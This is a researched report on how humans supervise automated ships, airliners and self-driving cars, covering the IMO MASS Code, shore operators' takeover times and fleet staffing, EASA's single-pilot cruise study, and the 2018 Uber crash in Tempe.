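To approve an autonomous ship, a government must be satisfied that the ship reaches the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis writes for the classification society DNV that the aim is safety at least equivalent to conventional operation. The two wordings could lead to different decisions. The rules expect an officer to stay awake with the watch alarm on, but on *Kairit* and *NCL Salten* the officer slept and the alarm was off. An autonomous ship that was only as safe as the existing fleet, which includes those two ships, would therefore be less safe than the rules expect.

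The Code also doesn't specify which conventional ship to use for comparison. A new ship with three watch officers and an old ship with a tired crew are both conventional. For a given route, the fairest choice is probably the ship that would otherwise carry the cargo.

Accident rates could provide direct proof of safety, but only slowly, as with software that replaces a maritime pilot. If conventional ships on a route have one serious accident in every 100 years of service, a fleet of five autonomous ships would have to operate for about 60 years without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its accident rate was no higher. The fleet would also have to stay much the same during that time, which it won't, because companies update software. A record built up with the old software is weaker evidence about the new software, and the Code requires a new risk assessment for the affected parts when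 a change alters how the ship operates.

Governments will therefore rely mainly on engineering evidence. The company first describes how the ship will work, where it will sail and who will do what. It then lists what could go wrong, including single events that could disable several systems at once, and adds independent safeguards in proportion to the risk. Simulations and equipment tests follow, then trials with the real ship. Kasimatis expects approval to remain case by case. However, an assessment cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of.

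Trials with a crew aboard could narrow the gap between the two kinds of evidence. The Code allows a ship to begin work on a provisional certificate, with additional safeguards during testing. If the crew took control 40 times in 1,000 crossings, and simulator replays showed that two of those situations would have led to an accident without the crew's intervention, then p, the rate of dangerous failures without a supervisor, would be about two per 1,000 crossings. The company could then test its shore operators on the same 40 situations in the simulator. Their responses to the two dangerous ones would give a first idea of q, the share of failures they catch, and any accident they caused in the other 38 would count towards h. Two dangerous situations are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a larger fleet could collect hundreds without having hundreds of accidents.

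How much of this information governments will collect depends on a decision that IMO has yet to make. Its Maritime Safety Committee meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*. IMO plans to set up a working group there that will develop a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which governments submit data on how the voluntary Code works. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the committee to finish the framework at that session. Work on the binding version is due in 2028 and adoption by July 2030, so starting the phase late would leave little time to gather evidence.

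Da Luz argues that the phase should test the system under stress, not just count voyages without casualties. Situations worth testing include poor connections, competing alerts from several ships, and attempts to override the software under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions would be especially informative. This approach is sensible if analysts also get the number of voyages and the data are kept long enough. The Code requires ships to keep their logs for at least 30 days, which is enough after a collision but may be too short for a near miss that nobody reports until later.

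While the Code is voluntary, even a good framework would produce a biased sample, because careful companies are more likely to apply for certificates and share their failures. The reported rates may therefore look better than those of the whole industry. Making reporting mandatory, even before the rest of the Code becomes binding, would reduce this bias.

### Vessels in service and on trial

*Marit*, an all-electric Norwegian vessel, crosses the Oslofjord with two people aboard who can take control if necessary. Its designers intended it to cross without a crew, but it was still awaiting final approval in July 2026, Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. For now, its supervisors are at the scene and have only one vessel to watch. Logging each time they act, and why, could provide the record of interventions described above.

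*Reach Remote 1* is a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that maps and inspects the seabed. Its operators work from shore, with a full view of its condition on their screens. According to Krogness, using it instead of a large offshore ship reduces emissions by 90% and crew numbers by 75%. If the larger ship needed 20 people, the small one would still need five. The operators supervise the vessel about as closely as they would if somebody were on the bridge.

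*Reach Remote 1* also does different work from a cargo ship. A survey vessel can often stop and wait for instructions, and it does little damage if it drifts into something. A loaded container ship entering a port has much less room to stop and wait. Good results from *Reach Remote 1* would support the use of remote links and shore controls, but would not show that the same operators could bring a large ship through heavy traffic.

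The container ship *Yara Birkeland* comes closer to ordinary trade. Kasimatis describes it as the first fully electric, autonomous container ship, and it has operated under human supervision since 2022. Even if it had no accidents in those four years, its true rate could be as high as three accidents in four years by the same 95% standard, so one ship's record cannot settle the question of safety.

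In June 2026 the 135-metre container vessel *Letitia* left one terminal in Rotterdam, sailed along the river among ordinary traffic and docked at another. An automated system steered, watched for other vessels and avoided them. Its developers plan to use parts of it in products that assist the skipper, who remains responsible and can intervene at any moment, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*. The run showed that the system could complete a difficult passage once. A port authority would also want to know how often it fails and how often a skipper who has come to trust it notices when it does. Measuring the failure rate would take many runs in different weather.

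None of these operations yet provides evidence that one person can safely supervise a fleet. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, report that most remote operations centres have one operator for each vessel. They knew of no published demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. The commercial case depends on this kind of supervision. Håvard Nordahl of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF told Krogness that ships need to become more independent "so that one crew can oversee multiple vessels".

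### How long it takes to take control

The table shows how far a ship travels while an operator ashore takes control, at 10 knots and at 16 knots, the speed of *NCL Salten* and *Solong*.

| Takeover time | Distance at 10 knots | Distance at 16 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50 metres | 80 metres |
| 20 seconds | 100 metres | 165 metres |
| 60 seconds | 310 metres | 490 metres |
| 5 minutes | 1,540 metres | 2,470 metres |

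In 20 seconds at 10 knots, *Letitia* would travel less than its own length. That distance hardly matters in open water, but in a channel it can mean the ship runs aground instead of just turning late. If another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap closes by twice that distance. The operator's first order also takes time to have an effect, because a large ship turns slowly and stops even more slowly.

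The few experiments suggest that 20 seconds is optimistic for a takeover. According to Christensen and colleagues, Shyshova and colleagues (2024) found in their first results on highly automated inland vessels that takeovers can be expected to last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. In real scenarios, other traffic, poor visibility and doubt about whether the alert is genuine would probably lengthen the time.

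In a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues (2024), operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels than when they supervised one. Takeovers also turned out differently depending on whether operators had 20 or 60 seconds. A lack of decision support, meaning tools that help the operator judge the situation and choose an action, made the effect worse.

Together, the two studies suggest that an operator with only 20 seconds may often have no realistic chance to take over. The studies involved different tasks, so it would be wrong to subtract one's times from the other's. The result for three vessels should still concern companies that plan to have each person supervise many more.

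Wróbel and colleagues (2025) used a survey to study response times on conventional merchant ships. Their results suggest that people can need minutes to walk to the controls, understand the situation and respond. The time available in a dangerous situation was also several minutes, and both times varied widely. An operator ashore doesn't have to walk to the controls, but has to understand the situation through a screen. Survey answers are less reliable than timed takeovers, since people may misjudge how fast they would act.

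These times are a strong reason to make the ship keep itself safe until somebody is ready. Under the Code, a ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for must enter a "fallback state", a safe condition chosen in advance, such as holding position, slowing down or anchoring. It must alert the operators as it does so. A ship may need more than one fallback state, because anchoring does not work in deep water and stopping in a narrow channel can block other ships.

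The right fallback can depend on what an obstacle means. A ship should keep its distance when a flag shows that divers are in the water, but radar may detect only a small boat. Christensen and colleagues built a system that marks several short, safe paths on a camera image. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets pictures and text, then picks one or holds the vessel in place. The operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

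The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. The system's choices matched people's judgements better than simple rules based on the shape of the unobstructed water did, and they kept the vessel farther from fires. In a trial on the water, the whole sequence worked, from the alert to the operator taking control. These results are promising, but the trial involved only one vessel, and the system relies on a camera that may not work in fog or darkness. The system might give an operator supervising several ships more time, but whether that would be enough is untested.

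### One person for several ships

Having one operator supervise several ships seems efficient because each ship needs help only occasionally. Suppose that each ship needs the operator's full attention 2% of the time, or about half an hour a day, and that ships get into difficulty independently. The table shows how often at least two ships would need the operator at once. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds generally.

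| Ships per operator | Hours a year with two or more needing attention |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 34 |
| 10 | 142 |

Ten ships that each need attention 2% of the time take up only a fifth of one operator's time, but the operator faces competing demands for 142 hours a year, about 14 times as many as an operator with three ships. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to staffing, because a manager relying on it might conclude that the operator could supervise more ships.

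Ships wait for attention much less often when operators share the work. If three operators each supervise ten ships, at least one operator will have two or more ships needing attention at once for about 420 hours a year. If the three share all 30 ships, a ship has to wait only when four or more need attention at once, which happens for about 25 hours a year. Krogness reports that Kongsberg Maritime, which develops this kind of technology, plans a similar system that transfers responsibility to another shore crew when several ships have problems at once. The other crew would need time to understand a ship they had not been watching, so the benefit would be smaller than in the example.

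The calculation fails when one event affects many ships. A storm could put ten of them in difficulty within minutes, and a faulty software update could affect a whole fleet. Sharing the work between operators then offers little protection, because they all become busy at once. IMO requires centres to treat an abnormal situation affecting more than one ship as an alarm. Their screens must also sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass some to a colleague, though passing them on helps only if a colleague is free.

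The Code sets no maximum number of ships per person. Each ship has its own document setting out the minimum staff, and a centre that runs several ships needs a combined plan, which every government involved must approve. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review. This flexibility makes sense because three ships in mid-ocean may demand less attention than one in a harbour. But it also leaves companies with a financial reason to argue for more ships per person, and governments have hardly any experiments to check those claims against.

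Staffing for the worst case would mean having one operator ready for every ship. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, so 30 ships would need 150 operators, compared with 15 if three shared desks were enough. Thirty ships with crews of eight, the size of *Kairit*'s, would carry 240 people, not counting those on leave. Worst-case staffing would therefore save some labour, but far less than companies hope. The operators would also spend most of their shifts with almost nothing to do, which is when people are worst at noticing trouble.

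A cheaper approach would be to plan for the ships that cannot wait for help. In a storm, a ship far from land may be able to hold its position safely for an hour, while one in a narrow channel needs help at once. A company with three operators on duty could schedule its ships so that no more than three were in difficult waters at the same time. Delays would sometimes force the centre to hold a ship outside those waters. This would limit the fleet's output, but the number of operators would depend on how many ships might need urgent help at once. Driverless taxi companies face a similar queue for remote help, though their cars can usually stop more easily than ships.

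All of these arrangements assume that a ship's software can detect when the ship is in trouble. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of remote supervisor. A backup operator follows the incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator waits for an alert. Only a backup operator can catch a failure that the software does not detect. If the software detected nine in ten of its dangerous failures, a passive operator who handled every alert perfectly would still miss the other tenth.

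Companies that want one crew to watch many ships are moving towards the passive role. Krogness writes that in the European research project SEAMLESS, operators see only the most critical information while everything is normal, and a ship's full display appears after an alert. This keeps the screens manageable, but if both the radar and the camera have missed a small fishing boat, the display will not change and the operator will have no reason to look. Checking each ship in turn would catch some silent failures, but it would reduce the number of ships a person can supervise.

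The review by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 100 studies, also found that unsafe actions by operators concentrate in handovers and emergencies. The review identifies where mistakes could occur and doesn't count accidents, but this finding fits the other evidence. Handovers deserve particular care because moving a ship between crews is the main remedy for overload. The Code allows only one place to have control at a time and requires both the ship and the centre to show clearly which one has control. That should prevent two operators from steering against each other, or from each thinking the other is in charge.

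### What a crew can do aboard

People aboard can repair machinery. An engineer may hear a pump running badly and replace a part before it fails, but an operator ashore sees only what the sensors measure and cannot change the part. A crewless ship therefore needs spare machinery that starts without help, and the Code requires backups for essential functions. Backups protect the ship against one broken pump but less well against bad fuel, which can stop both engines. A crew can at least change a filter, though that does not always fix the problem.

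Fire is even harder to handle from a distance. A crew can go and look, close a door or cool a hot wall with a hose. In place of a crew, the Code relies on detectors, a separate means of confirming the fire, and extinguishing systems that an operator can start from shore. A fire in a single compartment must not leave the ship out of control, although it may force the ship into a fallback state if the compartment contains control equipment. One advantage of an empty ship is that an operator can flood a burning space with gas without first making sure that everybody has left. But if the first attempt fails, firefighters must come from elsewhere.

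If the connection to shore is lost, a crew can sail on, but a crewless ship has only its software and its fallback state. The Code requires the connection to survive any single failure, and the ship's machinery must be able to keep it in a safe state if the connection is lost anyway. If a satellite outage cut off 30 ships, 150 operators could do no more to help than 15, so the ships must be able to stay safe without help from shore until the outage ends.

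A crew can also rescue others. International law obliges masters to help people in danger at sea, and the Code extends this duty to masters ashore, with equipment that survivors can use without a crew. Da Luz points out that a master cannot fulfil the duty if the ship's design makes rescue impossible. An automatic ladder may help someone who can climb it, but an unconscious person in the water needs someone to lift them out.

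One argument for removing the crew is that nobody aboard could then be hurt. If *Solong* had had no crew, Mark Angelo Pernia would not have died in the accident. Crewless ships would also prevent many falls and mooring accidents, though some of the danger would move to the technicians who service the ships in port. A shore centre could replace a tired operator within minutes, which is much harder on a ship with two watch officers, like *Kairit*. Krogness cites a 2021 forecast that the industry would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026, and notes that shore jobs would suit people who cannot live aboard, including wheelchair users.

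The two arguments are hard to weigh against each other because they concern different people. Suppose that two of every three deaths in ship accidents are among the ship's own crew. A crewless ship could then have three times as many accidents without increasing total deaths, but deaths among people on other vessels and on shore would triple. Unlike the crew, a family in a small boat did not take on the risk as part of a paid job. A government could reasonably refuse to accept more collisions in exchange for fewer deaths overall. The Code requires a risk assessment to cover people aboard, the environment and the ship itself, but it contains no rule for weighing these against each other.

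The balance also depends on the route. On a short crossing such as *Marit*'s, a boat could bring an engineer or firefighters fairly quickly, and the ship could wait near the shore if its connection failed. In the middle of an ocean, help may be days away, although there are fewer ships and obstacles to hit. Governments could approve crewless ships first on short routes with rescue services nearby, and require a small maintenance crew on longer ones. Under the Code's current wording, such a crew would need a master aboard, even if the navigators worked ashore.

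## The two-pilot rule in airliners

An airliner in trouble over the Atlantic cannot stop and wait for help, as a ship in open water often can. Someone has to keep it flying and decide where to land, and on today's flights two pilots share that work. One flies while the other monitors and checks the first pilot's actions, which pilots call cross-checking. If the pilot flying enters a wrong altitude, the pilot monitoring should notice before the aircraft reaches it.

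The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. But one pilot is sometimes effectively alone while the other goes to the toilet or takes "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit seat followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. On very long flights, airlines add a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can sleep in turns while two stay at the controls.

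Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly an airliner alone for part or all of a flight. In single-pilot cruise, officially called "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly for long stretches of the cruise while the other slept, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly alone from take-off to landing.

### The European study

According to EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, the agency commissioned a €930,000 study of both ideas. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led it, with the German Aerospace Center and three smaller partners. The researchers listed what two pilots do in normal flight and in emergencies such as a fire, a fuel leak or a hijacking. They then worked through each situation again with one pilot asleep, using earlier research, interviews with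 industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

EASA published the results in June 2025. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody could currently show that single-pilot cruise was as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA adopted this conclusion, but only for current cockpits and within the limits of the research. The main concerns were incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, lost cross-checks and toilet breaks.

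### A pilot who falls ill alone

Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among commercial pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, presumably per flight hour. They assumed solo stretches of up to 150 minutes, and at that rate a pilot would be incapacitated in about one 150-minute stretch in 400,000. Medical examinations cannot predict more than half of such events.

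Pilots in the survey reported noticing milder impairment, or "subtle incapacitation", in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, which is about 2,000 times the rate of sudden collapse (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). They answered from memory, and the survey did not define the term, so their answers probably include a good deal of ordinary tiredness. But a tired pilot is in a much better position with an alert colleague than alone.

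In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague. The European researchers found no equipment that could match a second pilot at this. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, but sunglasses or poor light may defeat them. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would discover a collapse after seven and a half minutes on average and might miss mild confusion. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew. A button that the pilot must press at intervals would have the same weakness as a ship's bridge watch alarm, because an awake but inattentive pilot could keep pressing it.

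If the sleeping pilot needs several minutes to take over during cruise, the delay may do no harm, because the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady. But somebody or something has to wake that pilot, so Simons et al. (2025) argue that airlines should not introduce single-pilot cruise without reliable monitoring and alerting, and automation that keeps the aircraft safe until the pilot takes over.

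A sudden loss of cabin pressure allows much less time. At 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen. The researchers doubted that the sleeping pilot could wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time. If the pilot flying also failed to put on a mask, a single fault would disable both pilots. An automatic emergency descent would reduce this danger, and the researchers assumed that aircraft approved for single-pilot cruise would have this function.

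### Tired at the controls, or just awake

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m. after sleeping less than four hours on average. From 6:30 a.m., the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the other seat.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue during the solo stretch. Both captains who completed the full 150 minutes also reported strong boredom. Several captains believed they had briefly nodded off. One whose stretch ended early said he would soon have woken his colleague anyway because he expected to be fatigued.

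These results do not show that being alone caused the fatigue. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the captains might have become just as tired with an awake first officer beside them. They also could not have the coffee and sugary drinks they would normally have used to stay alert. The first officers on the two full stretches slept for 99 minutes on average. That sleep might leave a crew fresher for landing, but the experiment was too short to measure this benefit.

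Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. To test its effect, the researchers cut the solo stretch short for three crews by closing the destination airport after 67 minutes, then set off an engine fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire 40 minutes after a full solo stretch ended, when the grogginess should have worn off.

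| Average time from the start of the fire | Resting pilot awake for about an hour (2 crews) | Resting pilot just awake (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The crews with a newly woken pilot did the urgent steps almost as fast. They took much longer to clear the warning, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but the researchers did not consider that step urgent. More worryingly, one of the three newly woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, and his captain had to do both jobs. The test was also fairly mild, since the pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had slept only 38 minutes on average and woke from light sleep. In a review of research on sleep inertia,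 Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon called any extrapolation to pilots' performance hypothetical.

A rule could bar newly woken pilots from making decisions until they recover, but they may not obey it. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) told returning pilots to spend 15 minutes only catching up on the situation. In 11 of 18 simulated flights, the pilots started helping too early. They had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, not sleeping, so they had good reason to feel alert. But people are poor judges of their own grogginess, and a captain who wakes to an emergency is also unlikely to sit and watch.

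### Decisions without a second opinion

That experiment, in an Airbus A350 simulator, also gives the best evidence on cross-checking. Nine crews each flew two scenarios. In one, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The commander was out of the cockpit when each problem began, and the other pilot had to decide when to call for help.

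During the medical emergency, four of the nine lone pilots called the commander back after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited until the heart attack. Those who called earlier tended to have less work to do alone, but pilots said that on a real flight they would feel pressure not to wake the commander without good reason.

In eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot diverted to another airport without waiting for the commander to return and recover. Four of those eight choices changed after the commander came back. One pilot chose Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport, and realized this only while explaining his decision to his colleague. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because a second warning sounded.

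Changing a decision did not necessarily avert an accident, since the first choice may have been safe but inconvenient. Sometimes both pilots missed the same thing. One returning commander also chose Lisbon at first, having overlooked the same closure. After the hydraulic failures, three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, which was still available. The result ruled out every nearby runway, so they flew on to London, about an hour farther, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible. Some may have done this deliberately for a longer runway, but the researchers could not tell.

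Three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failures at least 8 out of 10, even with a working autopilot, while another rated his close to zero. Several said an older Airbus would have been much harder to manage alone. But no flight in the experiment had both pilots present throughout, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes a full crew would have made.

### When the pilot needs the toilet

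Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average, and a solo stretch would last up to two and a half. Pilots in the A320 experiment thought the lack of toilet breaks might be a bigger problem than fatigue. A pilot who cannot wait would have to hand control to a colleague who may still be groggy, or fly while too uncomfortable to concentrate.

Shorter stretches would help the pilot flying but give the other less time to sleep. Pilots in the experiment took about 14 minutes to fall asleep and had to be awake for 20 minutes before returning to duty. A 90-minute stretch would therefore leave at most 56 minutes of sleep. Airlines could put a toilet within the secure cockpit area, but the pilot flying would still have to leave the controls to use it.

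### What "not demonstrated" means

EASA did not find that single-pilot cruise would cause more accidents. Fatal accidents are so rare that experiments with nine and five crews could not detect even a doubling of the rate. Rutten and colleagues said that their A350 study could identify possible hazards but not estimate how likely they were.

The evidence is stronger for some hazards of flying with one pilot than for others. The researchers expected that, with current equipment, a lone pilot's incapacitation would go unnoticed for longer. That is a disadvantage, even if nobody knows how often it would lead to a crash. They found no complete replacement for the cross-checks between two pilots. The effect of flying alone on fatigue is unknown.

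The researchers also could not assess the aircraft that manufacturers intend to build, because the manufacturers did not give them details of the new systems. A cockpit that detected illness reliably and checked a pilot's decisions might give a different result. The manufacturers are confident they can achieve equal safety and are preparing their own safety cases, but their confidence is weak evidence without published details.

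EASA requires the people proposing the change to prove that it is safe enough. This is reasonable when a mistake could kill hundreds of passengers and the present system works well. The requirement could itself reduce safety if the extra sleep allowed by the change made crews better at landing, but nobody has measured that benefit.

EASA has kept the two-pilot rule and focused its rulemaking on improving cockpits for two pilots. It envisages a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors pilots' alertness and protects against security threats. It would consider smaller crews only after these technologies had proved beneficial in normal two-pilot service. Gilbert noted in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first.

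Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots whose jobs are at risk, called the proposal "commercially driven", according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, has said he would like to see one pilot flying the airline's Boeing 737s. Manufacturers would gain a selling point. According to minutes published by EASA, representatives of Dassault, Embraer and pilots' unions attended a workshop for the study. The pilots in the simulators may also have had views about their future, so their actions are better evidence than their reports of how hard the flying was.

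Rutten and colleagues expected no savings unless regulators also let a crew of two work longer shifts, and they saw no sign of such a change. With longer shifts, some flights could reach their destination only if both pilots got their planned rest. Waking a colleague might then mean landing somewhere else, which would make a lone pilot even more reluctant to ask for help.

### What happens on flights with one pilot

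Charter companies already fly small aircraft with one pilot, which can be fatal if that pilot collapses. Rutten and colleagues cite American data for 1980 to 1989, which list 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights. These led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases in the same decade, and the other pilot landed safely every time.

If the 51 cases are representative, the second pilot's success rate is at least 94%, with 95% confidence. That is strong evidence for having a second pilot in case the first collapses. The charter figures are less useful for estimating a rate, because a lone pilot who falls ill and recovers may never report it, while a crash always attracts investigators. The charter aircraft also lacked the automatic landing systems now available.

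The overall accident rates of small aircraft would be a poor guide to the safety of single-pilot airliners. Certification rules accept a higher risk of system failure in small aircraft, partly because a crash would kill fewer people than in an airliner, which can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers. Training also differs. In 2014 EASA proposed at least eight hours of initial training in managing a cockpit for pilots who fly complex aircraft alone, compared with 24 for those in crews. Any of these differences could cause a higher accident rate in small aircraft, and a low rate would not show that one person could manage a large jet.

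The usual medical standard for airline pilots shows how much regulators rely on the second pilot. The "1% rule" accepts a 1% chance of incapacitation per year, or about one in a million per hour. About a tenth of flight time, near take-off and landing, is critical. The rule assumes that the other pilot fails to recover the aircraft in one of every hundred incapacitations during that time:

0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000000001

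This gives one accident from incapacitation per billion flight hours. With a lone pilot, an incapacitation at any point in the flight leads to a crash unless something else lands the aircraft. To meet the same target, that backup could fail in at most one of every thousand incapacitations.

### Do two people check better than one?

A second pilot helps catch more of the automation's errors only if the two pilots don't always miss the same ones. If each misses 30% of the errors independently of the other, both miss only 9%, but if they always miss the same errors, together they still miss 30%.

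*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared students who carried out simulated flight tasks alone with students who worked in pairs. An automated aid monitored the system but sometimes failed to report a problem or gave an instruction that other instruments contradicted. Pairs missed the unreported problems and followed the false instructions about as often as individuals did. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) found that professional pilots working in crews also tended to make these errors.

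Pairs may do no better because both people trust the same aid, or because each expects the other to check it, as happened with the lookout on *Misje Verde*. But an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest advantage for crews, so finding no difference does not prove that there is none. Likewise, EASA's failure to find proof of equal safety does not prove that single-pilot cruise is dangerous. The aid in the experiment also failed far more often than a real autopilot does.

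Second pilots do better at other tasks. In the hydraulic-leak tests by Kramer and colleagues, full crews were much quicker to start the right checklist. Audit data cited by the pilots' union ALPA show that crews routinely deal with malfunctions on flights that end safely. Unlike the audit data, the 51 safe recoveries show the second pilot's contribution separately from the first's.

This evidence suggests that a second pilot is most valuable for assisting or replacing a colleague and for questioning the colleague's decisions, and less valuable for catching errors in automation that both pilots trust. Automated checks could catch some of those errors, including in cockpits with two pilots. To replace the second pilot, however, automation would also have to assist, take over from and question the other pilot, which people demonstrably do well.

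### When the pilot is the danger

On 24 March 2015 the first officer of a Germanwings airliner waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, then locked the door and deliberately flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The captain could not get back in because airlines had reinforced cockpit doors against hijackers. The crash belongs in h, the term for accidents that a supervisor causes.

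Within days EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant usually took their place. The attendant could not fly the aircraft, but could open the door. In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. German airlines, including Germanwings' parent company Lufthansa, dropped the practice in 2017, arguing that it did not improve safety and that changing places kept the door open for longer.

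A second pilot could raise or lower the risk of a deliberate crash, because there are twice as many people who might attempt one, but each can try to stop the other. If every pilot poses the same very small risk, adding a second makes the flight safer only if a colleague would prevent more than half of the attempts, and a colleague locked out of the cockpit can prevent almost none.

Single-pilot cruise would therefore combine the disadvantages of having one pilot and having two. Either pilot might be dangerous, and one would regularly be alone at the controls for up to two and a half hours while the other slept. A pilot sleeping in the cockpit could wake and intervene, but one in a bunk outside might be locked out. Deliberate crashes by pilots are extremely rare, so this risk alone should not decide whether to allow single-pilot cruise, but a system that lets a lone pilot refuse entry needs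 some other protection.

### Help from the ground, or from the aircraft itself

A qualified person on the ground could replace the second pilot. Rutten and colleagues saw little point in giving each flight its own ground pilot, because the airline would still employ two pilots per flight and the two would find it harder to communicate. The commercial case therefore depends on one person supporting several flights, which brings the same problems of boredom and competing demands as supervising several ships from shore.

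The aircraft would need a secure and reliable data link, and attackers already jam and falsify satellite navigation signals. A fault that cut the link while the pilot was ill would leave nobody in control. A ground pilot could still offer a useful second opinion on where to divert, because the lone pilots in the A350 experiment often struggled with that decision and usually had several minutes to make it.

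Automatic emergency landing does not depend on a person elsewhere. Some small aircraft have a system that a passenger can start with a button and that can start itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. It chooses an airport, flies there and lands. In December 2025 Garmin confirmed the first use of its Autoland system from start to finish in a real emergency, when a Beechcraft King Air landed near Denver after losing cabin pressure. According to the operator, the two pilots aboard were conscious and chose to leave the system in control.

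The landing showed that such a system can work outside a test, but not that it would work 999 times in a thousand. An airliner is harder to land automatically at short notice, because it needs a longer runway and may be hours from one. Near the ground, the system would have to recognise an incapacitated pilot almost at once, without taking control from a healthy pilot making an unusual but correct manoeuvre.

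An airliner that could do all this could fly itself. The remaining pilot would mostly monitor and would have to make difficult decisions without warning, the work Bainbridge thought people did worst. EASA's plan to introduce the new systems with two pilots still aboard would allow a fairer test. Airlines could compare the system's judgments of a pilot's fitness with what the colleague in the next seat saw, and learn how often it missed a real problem or raised a false alarm while somebody was there to correct it.

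## Safety drivers and monitors in self-driving cars

Companies developing self-driving cars already test new systems with people aboard to correct them, as EASA proposes for airliners. But a safety driver on a city street may have only a second or two to deal with a fault, while the crew of a cruising airliner often has minutes.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a multi-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with only its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, on board. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's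 data and a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
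| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

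Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It expected the safety driver to act during that second, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to make it less severe.

Vasquez's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show that she had not touched it.

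### The brakes that Uber switched off

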